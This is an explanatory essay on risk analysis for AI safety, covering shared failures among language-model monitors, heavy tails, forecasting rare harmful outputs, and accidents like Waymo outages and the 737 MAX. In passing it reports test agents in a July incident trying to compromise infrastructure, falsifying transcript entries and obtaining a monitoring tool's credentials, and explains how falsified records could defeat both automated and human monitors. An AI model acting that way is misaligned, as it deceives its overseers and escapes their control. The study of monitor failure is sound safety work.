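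An operator can change one factor by changing a model's surroundings and leaving the model as it is. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the standing instructions and software setup from its coding product, and attempts to compromise infrastructure fell to under 1% of their previous rate. Cutting a network connection similarly lowers exposure without making the model less capable. Training or replacing a model, by contrast, changes more than one factor. Even when only the surroundings change, the effect depends on the model's capability, because a barrier that contains one model may not contain its successor.

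### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Developers usually rely on several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In a common-cause failure, several of them fail for the same reason. For example, two smoke alarms on the same electrical circuit both stop working when the fuse blows.

OpenAI's products have classifiers that block dangerous requests, instructions to the model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. The July agents had none of these because they were running in a research test. Turning off the classifiers helped the test measure what the models could do, which was its purpose, but the same setting also left out the other two protections.

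Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with the beta-factor model. Let Q be the chance that a safeguard fails when somebody needs it, and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause it shares with the other safeguard. Each safeguard then fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)Q, and both fail together from the shared cause with probability βQ. For two similar safeguards:

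P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

If two components each fail 1% of the time and do so independently, they fail together once in 10,000 uses. If a tenth of each component's failures come from a shared cause, the probability that they fail together is 0.009² + 0.001, or about once in 925 uses, nearly eleven times as often.

| Safeguards | All fail, with no shared causes | All fail, with a tenth of failures shared |
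|---|---|---|
| Two, each failing 1% of the time | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| Three, each failing 1% of the time | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, each failing 0.1% of the time | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |

A third safeguard of the same kind adds almost no protection, because the shared cause defeats it too. Making both safeguards ten times as reliable makes it about ten times less likely that both fail, compared with a hundred times if their failures were independent. The model somewhat underestimates the benefit of a third safeguard, because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every safeguard, when in practice one might survive.

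Automated monitors and human investigators could fail for the same reason, because both depend on records of what agents did. An agent that falsified those records well enough could defeat both. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it received, and all of those entries were obvious small tests. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither describes a case where falsified records hid a serious action.

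### How often language models make the same mistakes

When one model checks another, β depends on how much their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

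For safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, a β of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Measured correlations between language models are usually higher. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. If those correlations held for safeguards that fail 1% of the time, two from the same family would fail together about once in 270 uses, and two from different families about once in 370. This is only an illustration, because the tested models made errors much more than 1% of the time.

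*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a much stronger overlap in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model across 568 questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

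More capable models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Progress could then lower each safeguard's failure rate, Q, while raising the fraction of failures they share, β. If Q halved to 0.5% and β doubled to a fifth, both safeguards would fail together about once in 984 uses, hardly better than once in 925 before.

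Larger groups of models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine were worth about two independent votes:

Effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

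Adding more similar models would never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. People also disagree on many of the items, so some of these "errors" are debatable.

Taking a majority vote therefore helps little, and can hurt:

| Test | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
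| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Sentence relations, first set, 9 models | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence relations, second set, 9 models | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation, 9 models | 91.2% | 88.7% |

Comparing voting with the best single model sets a high standard, because a developer may not know beforehand which model is best. Safeguards also don't have to vote, since a single objection can be enough to stop an action. On Kohli's first set, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Sending every disagreement to a person would have left only those 29 errors unnoticed, compared with 282 for the best single model, but people would have had to review the other 681 items.

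Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number of cases, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

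### Making safeguards diverse

One response is to choose safeguards that fail for different reasons. Using a model from another family is the easiest way to try this, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered that rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The models erred so often that many of their errors would have coincided by chance. Diversity should matter more for safeguards that rarely fail, because nearly all of their joint failures come from shared causes. Chen found that among models of similar quality, a diverse group did better than repeated answers from one model.

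An evaluator can also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Safeguards of different kinds are more independent of each other than two language models are. A network block does not rely on interpreting a transcript correctly, and a person can still review alerts when a model's training has a gap. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from the incident and called for overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks. Independence is harder to achieve against an intelligent attacker, which can attack each control in turn. By 19 July, for example, the agents had obtained credentials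 belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool.

Hugging Face benefited from model diversity without having planned to. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The switch worked because GLM-5.2 did not share the problem that had caused all the commercial models to fail.

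### People with several roles

People can fill all three roles too. A nurse can carry an infection into a ward, catch one from a patient, and be the first to notice an outbreak. Hospitals still use risk analysis. They vaccinate nurses, keep sick ones at home and have somebody else check the infection records. An accountant can likewise steal, fall for a fraud or uncover one, so companies bring in outside auditors.

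OpenAI's staff also had more than one role in the July incident. They set up the tests, including the impossible tasks, and they were the safeguard that could have stopped the run in June. Even METR was not fully separate from OpenAI. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report.

The comparison with people shows that shared roles are manageable, but the usual remedies depend on people being different from one another. A second accountant has a different history and different loyalties from the first, whereas a second copy of GPT-5.6 Sol has the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, even if its instructions are different. When a company updates its model, it may also be doing something close to replacing all of a hospital's nurses overnight with copies of one new nurse.

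Organisations rarely let people investigate themselves, and the same practice could apply to models. METR could not have read all the transcripts without AI, but a model from another developer could have checked a sample of Sol's conclusions. If that model had open weights, OpenAI could have run it on its own computers without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

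## Rare events, heavy tails and unknown unknowns

Two safeguards can build an excellent record over years before a shared cause makes both fail. Risk analysts have several terms for events that a good record does not prepare people for, and writers often confuse them.

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if extreme losses are common enough to dominate the total. A known unknown is a hazard that somebody has identified but does not fully understand, such as a pipe that is corroding at an unknown rate. An unknown unknown is a hazard that nobody has identified.

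A black swan is an event with very large consequences that past experience gave people no reason to expect. Europeans believed that all swans were white until they saw black ones in Australia. Nassim Taleb popularised the term in a 2007 book, and Hendrycks's textbook calls black swans "essentially unpredictable unknowns". *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2023) uses the term more loosely for catastrophic tail events such as the COVID-19 pandemic, although epidemiologists had long warned of a pandemic.

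*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* illustrates the differences with the stock market crash of 1987, when US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. The crash was a heavy-tail event because it was so much larger than an ordinary day's movement. It was a known unknown to the few investors who saw it coming, but to nearly everybody else it was an unknown unknown and so a black swan. These investors were all watching the same market and differed in what they knew, so an analyst who calls a hazard unknown has to say who it is unknown to.

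### The five abstract hazards

The appendix to the 2021 agenda lists five "abstract hazards" that create risks. A chemical plant could have all of them:

| Abstract hazard | Example in a chemical plant | What the term describes |
|---|---|---|
| Known unknown | A pipe that is corroding at an unknown speed | What analysts know |
| Unknown unknown | A reaction between two cleaning products that nobody has considered | What analysts know |
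| Emergence | Two harmless processes that produce a toxic gas when combined | How a hazard arises |
| Long tail | An explosion far larger than any on record | How often events of each size occur |
| Adversaries and deception | A saboteur | A source of harm |

Only the saboteur is clearly a "potential source of harm" in the sense of Guide 51. When an inspector finds a corroding pipe, an unknown unknown becomes a known unknown, but the pipe is just as likely to burst as before. A long tail describes how often explosions happen and how large they are, but does not cause them. Emergence is a borderline case, because the toxic gas is a source of harm but "emergence" describes where the gas came from.

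The four researchers could reply that the five terms call for different kinds of work. Engineers can study a known unknown, but for an unknown unknown they need something like spare strength, which helps whatever the cause. The researchers also acknowledge that their five hazards overlap and that the list omits others, such as feedback loops.

The list of five hazards is useful as a checklist, but it works less well with the risk equation, which needs hazards that don't overlap. A new kind of cyberattack of record size would be an unknown unknown, a long-tail event and the work of an adversary, so an analyst who added up the risks from all five hazards would count it three times. "Known unknowns" is also too broad to guide research, since eleven of the agenda's twelve research problems have a tick for it.

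Engineers using the car industry standard ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and, separately, by whether they are safe or hazardous, according to Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks. An unknown scenario can therefore turn out to be harmless.

### When past averages mislead

Suppose that every accident in some industry costs at least $1 million, and that the chance of an accident costing more than x million dollars is:

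P(loss > x) = (1/x)^α

This is a Pareto distribution. The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 3, a loss ten times larger is a thousand times rarer, but if α is 1, it is only ten times rarer. The average loss, in millions of dollars, is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite otherwise.

When α = 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute $2.3 million to the average. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are ten times larger but ten times rarer, so they contribute another $2.3 million. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, and the ranges continue without limit, so the average is infinite.

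| Exponent α | Average loss | Chance that an accident costs over $100 million | Share of all losses from the worst 1% of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 1 in 158 | 66% |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 in 100 | Approaches 100% |

Past averages can mislead even when the true average is finite. With α at 1.1, about half of all records of 100 accidents contain no loss above $92 million. The average loss in those records is about $4 million, while the true average is $11 million. With α at 1 or below, there is no finite true average, and the recorded average tends to keep rising as accidents accumulate.

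No real loss is infinite, because an accident can't destroy more than exists. If α is 1 and no loss can exceed $1 billion, the average is about $7.9 million. If the limit is $100 trillion, it is about $19.4 million. The average now depends on the worst accident that could ever happen, which is unlikely to be in anybody's records. (This infinity comes from adding up ever larger losses, unlike the one that Hendrycks and Mazeika get by dividing by an ability to cope of zero.)

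The 2021 agenda predicts that machine learning systems will work in larger and more connected environments, with more feedback loops and therefore more extreme events. Its example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual prices and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. This is a reason to suspect a heavy tail, but one crash isn't enough to establish the tail exponent. An analyst who uses an exponent of 1.5 when the true value is 1.1 will underestimate the average loss by a factor of almost four.

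### The rule of three

A developer who worries about one particular kind of failure can simply count how often it happens. If it never happens during testing, the count is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still possible satisfies:

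(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The rule gives an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower. It assumes that failures are independent and that the tests resemble later uses.

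*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

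A perfect record is unlikely, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%. This would take about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove by test driving alone that their cars are safe enough to release. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to assess injury rates.

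Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. These figures are good evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, even though 270 million is close to 275 million, because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and has changed its software over the years. Waymo also collected the data by running its service, so the data could not have informed the initial decision about whether to allow it.

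### Koopman's ceiling

Engineers also use test drives to find and fix faults. Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, explains in *Software Risk and Autonomy* why this can stop working. He compares two cases in which cars meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In both, the cars drive a billion miles in testing, and engineers fix every kind of surprise that turns up.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
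|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| What testing finds | All kinds, about ten times each | 1% of the kinds |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, if the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, a billion miles of testing has made the cars only 1% better. They would have to drive about 69 billion miles to encounter even half of the kinds of event. Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling and warns in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that it could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving the cars and fixing the failures they find.

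Koopman uses "heavy tail" in a different sense from the Pareto example. Koopman's tail consists of many rare kinds of event, which could all be equally severe. A Pareto distribution of losses has a heavy tail because a few losses are enormous, and these could all be of one familiar kind. More testing of the usual sort is a poor way to deal with either kind of tail.

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, but engineers can partly check for one in their own records. If there are very many kinds of surprise, most of those seen will have turned up only once. Statisticians use this fact in the Good–Turing estimate:

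Rate of surprises of unseen kinds ≈ Kinds seen exactly once / Miles driven

In Koopman's second case, after a billion miles engineers would have seen about 990 kinds exactly once, so they could expect a new kind about every 1.01 million miles, which is correct. The estimate shows how often unknown unknowns will turn up, but not what they are or how severe they will be. It also assumes that the roads stay the same.

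Fixing each surprise is also harder than the example suggests. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points out that many surprises are unusual combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. But if a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Training on more examples does not always correct the mistake.

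Simulation is one way to find more surprises. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built a simulator that concentrates on rare crashes, so that testers don't have to wait for them on the road. Koopman objects that simulations test only situations somebody has thought of. He notes that robotaxi companies now rely on remote assistants, people who help when a car is unsure what to do. For this to work, the car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant needs enough time and information to give it.

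### One power cut and many cars

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and the delays added to the congestion.

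*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride across the city. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose a company's staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number they receive to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help has to wait 15 minutes, even though the staff are still answering 40 requests a minute.

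A failure rate for single cars does not show how likely many cars are to fail at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day, so that one car a day stalls on average. If the stalls are independent, ten or more cars will stall on the same day about once in nine million days. If every stall has the same cause, all 1,000 cars will stall together on an average of one day in 1,000, and none will stall on the other days. A city can deal with one stalled car a day, but a thousand at once could block its fire engines.

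This weakens a common argument for releasing a system before engineers know all its surprises. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe this approach as watching for unusual situations and responding to each near miss before a similar one causes harm. They add that a company would also have to deal with "correlated activation of edge cases", because some failures are neither random nor independent.

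Waymo had already programmed its cars for dark signals, so the power cut was not an unknown unknown. It was closer to a known unknown, because the company did not know how many cars would send requests for help at once. Waymo later promised to improve how its software handles power cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

After that update, other events still stopped many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several blocked traffic because they could not get through flooded streets. Engineers who prepare for each trigger separately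 can miss the next one, but a plan for clearing many stranded cars at once could help with all of them.

### Forecasting what a language model rarely does

Testers of language models have an advantage over road testers, because they can put the same request to a model thousands of times. The model's answers vary, so a request it almost always refuses may occasionally produce a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

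Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. For each test request, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. They then took the ten highest probabilities and extended the trend to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10^6, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will keep falling in the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

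| Share of requests | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Top 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Top 0.01% | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failure. But among 100,000 requests, the developer should expect one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

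Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a developer overconfident.

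This method gives more information than the rule of three because it measures how close each request came to failing. After 900 clean tests, the rule of three could show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 300. But the new method requires the developer to assume that the trend continues beyond the data. The longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues tested covered a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

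Even if no single request is likely to work, the total risk can be high. For n requests with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this comes to 63%.

Measuring such small chances takes many samples, but Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model gives some harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that innocent changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a good result for one wording is weak evidence about another.

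Both methods require testers to name a behaviour and have a way to recognise it. They can therefore quantify known unknowns, but they can't reveal a kind of harm that nobody has thought to look for.

### Nines of reliability and the lifetime of civilisation

Hendrycks and Mazeika claim that each extra nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in the chance of failure, makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. The claim follows if catastrophes are modelled as a Poisson process, in which one is equally likely at every moment, at a rate of λ per year.

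The chance of surviving a short time Δt is about 1 − λΔt. A longer time t contains t/Δt such steps, so the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − λΔt)^(t/Δt), which approaches e^(−λt) as the steps get shorter. The average lifetime is the area under this curve:

Average lifetime = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ

With k nines of reliability per year, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 10^(−k). For small risks, this is almost equal to the rate λ, so the average lifetime is about 10^k years, and each additional nine makes it ten times longer. Even with an average lifetime of 1,000 years, the chance of a catastrophe in the first century is nearly 10%.

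Nobody knows λ, the yearly rate of existential catastrophe. By the rule of three, a century without one rules out only rates above about 3% a year, and it may not rule out even those, because people can only look back on a history they survived. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The average lifetime is then 5,050 years, almost all of it from the lower-risk case. An extra nine of safety, which cuts the risk tenfold in both cases, still raises that average tenfold, to 50,500 years. The tenfold gain therefore holds even though not knowing λ makes the forecast of how long civilisation will last unreliable.

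The gain does depend on λ being constant. The table shows what an extra nine achieves if the risk starts at 1% a year and then follows one of three paths:

| How the yearly risk changes | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | Even odds of catastrophe within 69 years | Even odds within 693 years |
| It doubles every five years | Even odds within 17 years | Even odds within 33 years |
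| It stays constant for 50 years, then disappears | 61% chance of surviving | 95% chance of surviving |

If the risk keeps doubling, the extra nine adds only about 16 years. If the risk disappears after 50 years, the extra nine raises the chance of a long future from 61% to 95%, which is still a very large gain but less than a 1.6-fold increase.

Other risks also limit what safer AI can achieve. Suppose AI and all other causes each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending civilisation, which would then last 500 years on average. Adding a nine to AI's reliability, which cuts its risk tenfold, raises the average to 909 years, and a second nine raises it only to 990. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that extra nines do not suffer "steeply diminishing returns", but this holds only if the nines apply to the total risk rather than to one risk among several.

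In a Poisson process, the rate also does not respond to what people do. In practice, companies may use a safer system more, which would push the yearly risk back up, and people may become more careful after a near miss, which would lower it. Hendrycks and Mazeika introduce their assumption with the word "simplistically", but it does show that a tenfold cut in a small risk can be as valuable as the one before it. Nines of reliability also count only the failures that somebody has defined, so a system can have many nines and still reliably do something harmful.

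### Precautions against hazards nobody has named

Some precautions help against many hazards, so engineers don't have to know which one is coming. The oldest is a safety margin. A bridge that can bear twice its expected load may survive an unusually heavy convoy, a batch of weak steel or a mistake in the calculations, even if nobody considered any of these. But the margin protects only against hazards that involve load, so it would not stop the bridge from swaying in the wind. Similarly, extra remote staff would help a taxi company with any surge in requests, but not if the telephone network failed.

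Developers can also release a system in stages. After n uses without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. If a developer then allows ten times as many uses, it should expect at most about 30 failures before deciding whether to continue. Going straight from 10,000 tests without a failure to a billion uses could lead to 300,000 failures.

Slow release works only if failures show up quickly and the first few are tolerable. It can also miss hazards that depend on scale. A trial with ten taxis, for example, would probably not have produced the backlog of requests that built up during the power cut.

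A third precaution is to prefer actions that people can undo. The 2021 agenda proposes research on agents that choose easily reversible actions over irreversible ones, which reduce people's later options. Companies can follow the same rule. Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that after Waymo's cars got stuck in the November floods, the company paused its San Francisco service again on 23 November 2026, this time before the next storms arrived. If the storms had been mild, Waymo would have lost some fares but could have restarted the service, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

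Arguing from unknown unknowns is dangerous because it can justify any precaution. No amount of testing can prove that a new model has no unidentified hazards, and the same is true of a vaccine, a bridge or a decision to delay the model's release. For example, a delayed model might have found the security flaw that attackers later used against a hospital.

Waiting also does harm that people can estimate. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which self-driving cars go on sale when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver, improve over time, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. The figure depends on assumptions about how fast the cars improve and how many people use them. But anyone who wants to delay the cars because of unknown hazards has to weigh those hazards against the deaths that a delay could cause.

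An appeal to unknown unknowns is more convincing when it compares options, because some systems have more room for surprises than others and there is evidence about which. Engineers can ask how often new kinds of failure still appear, how much the system differs from earlier ones, how many people a single failure could affect, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. By these tests, a new agent that controls a power grid deserves much more caution than a small update to a translation program. Analysts can similarly lower the probability of Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios as experience accumulates.

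Precautions against unnamed hazards also need a condition for ending them. Waymo set no end date for its storm pause, but a storm ends on its own. A developer that holds back a model because of hazards it can't name has to choose its own condition for going ahead, such as a million supervised uses without a new kind of serious failure.

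## Systemic hazards and accidents in which nothing fails

Hendrycks and Mazeika count pressure from investors and competitors among the systemic hazards. A developer that holds back a model for safety reasons has to resist pressure from investors who want revenue and from rivals who are about to release their own models. Hendrycks and Mazeika's list starts with safety culture, which is how the people who build a system think about safety. It also includes the cost of adding safety features, the staff and computing power a company gives its safety team, the judgment of its leaders, cuts to inspection and maintenance, and whether a field rewards people for safety work.

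*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives more space to insecure software and poor decisions. An intruder can take control of a model or steal one that its developer wants to keep private. The paper also warns that machine learning could make attacks cheaper and easier. Poor decisions matter because institutions may end up directing the most powerful models.

A weak safety culture does harm indirectly, such as through an inspection that nobody carries out, whereas a tank of chlorine can injure people by itself. The same weakness can lead to several kinds of accident.

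### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 2021 agenda uses the 737 MAX as a reason not to rely on competition and regulation alone to make products safe. To keep pace with its competitors, Boeing updated a design from the 1960s. The new, larger engines made the aircraft unstable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushes the nose down when it appears too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. On two flights, a false reading from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not keep the nose up. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

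The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, attributes the crashes to a combination of failures. Boeing's engineers had made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. Its managers were not open about MCAS, and pilots did not know about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, did not oversee the company closely enough. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee argued that the regulatory system is flawed if two aircraft of a compliant design can crash within five months.

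According to *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, an article from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements caused full nose-down trim after the sensor failed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. Both accounts can be true if the programmers correctly followed detailed instructions that didn't achieve the designers' broader aims.

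A sensor failed in the 737 MAX crashes, so they are not strictly a case in which nothing failed. But aircraft designers expect sensors to fail. A more reliable sensor would have made such crashes rarer, but it would not have changed the design that let the software push the nose down because of one bad reading, the training that left pilots unprepared, or the commercial pressure behind both.

### Accidents without a broken part

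*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at an English chemical plant in which every part worked. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of water to cool the reaction. Its programmers had been told to make it respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. The computer had just released catalyst into the reactor and had only started to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

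More reliable parts would not have prevented this. Leaving the controls alone is sensible when a plant is running steadily and dangerous when a reaction is heating up. Leveson therefore distinguishes safety from reliability. An engineer can test whether a valve opens when it should, but can't judge whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. Safety is an emergent property in the sense that it depends on how the parts interact.

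In Leveson's theory, accidents come from inadequate control. A controller, which can be a program, a person or a government agency, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses the commands using a process model, its picture of what the process is doing. An accident can follow when the model is wrong, the feedback is late or the commands don't keep the process within safe limits. On the 737 MAX, the MCAS software relied on a false angle-of-attack reading, and the pilots knew too little about the software. The FAA, a controller one level up, had fragmented oversight of MCAS.

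Investigators have more often described an accident as a chain of events and worked back to a root cause. Leveson uses a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, to show how arbitrary the choice of root cause can be. A pilot who wanted the radio beacon Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations that all fit these events. An investigator who wants someone to blame can stop at the pilot, who didn't check the new course. The other explanations include a chart that labelled the beacon differently from the computer, an airline that hadn't warned its crews about duplicate labels, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases.

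A chain of events also cannot represent feedback. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the plant's owners had cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff over a long period. A similar leak the year before had not been catastrophic. When cuts like these cause no disaster, they can look harmless, which encourages managers to make more. Eventually almost any mistake could have set off the disaster, so preventing the one that did would only have postponed it.

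Leveson accepts that chain-of-events models work well for accidents caused by broken parts in fairly simple systems. A weakness of her own theory is that it is hard to refute, because after any accident somebody can say that control was inadequate. The theory is more useful if analysts can apply it before an accident to find particular weaknesses in a system.

The theory also raises doubts about the 2021 agenda's idea that high reliability organisations might one day operate machine learning systems. These are organisations, such as air traffic control, that do dangerous work with few accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that such organisations owe much of their safety record to simpler systems. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another and keeps aircraft far apart, which leaves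 time to correct mistakes. Its staff also know almost everything technical about their work, whereas nobody understands a large language model that thoroughly.

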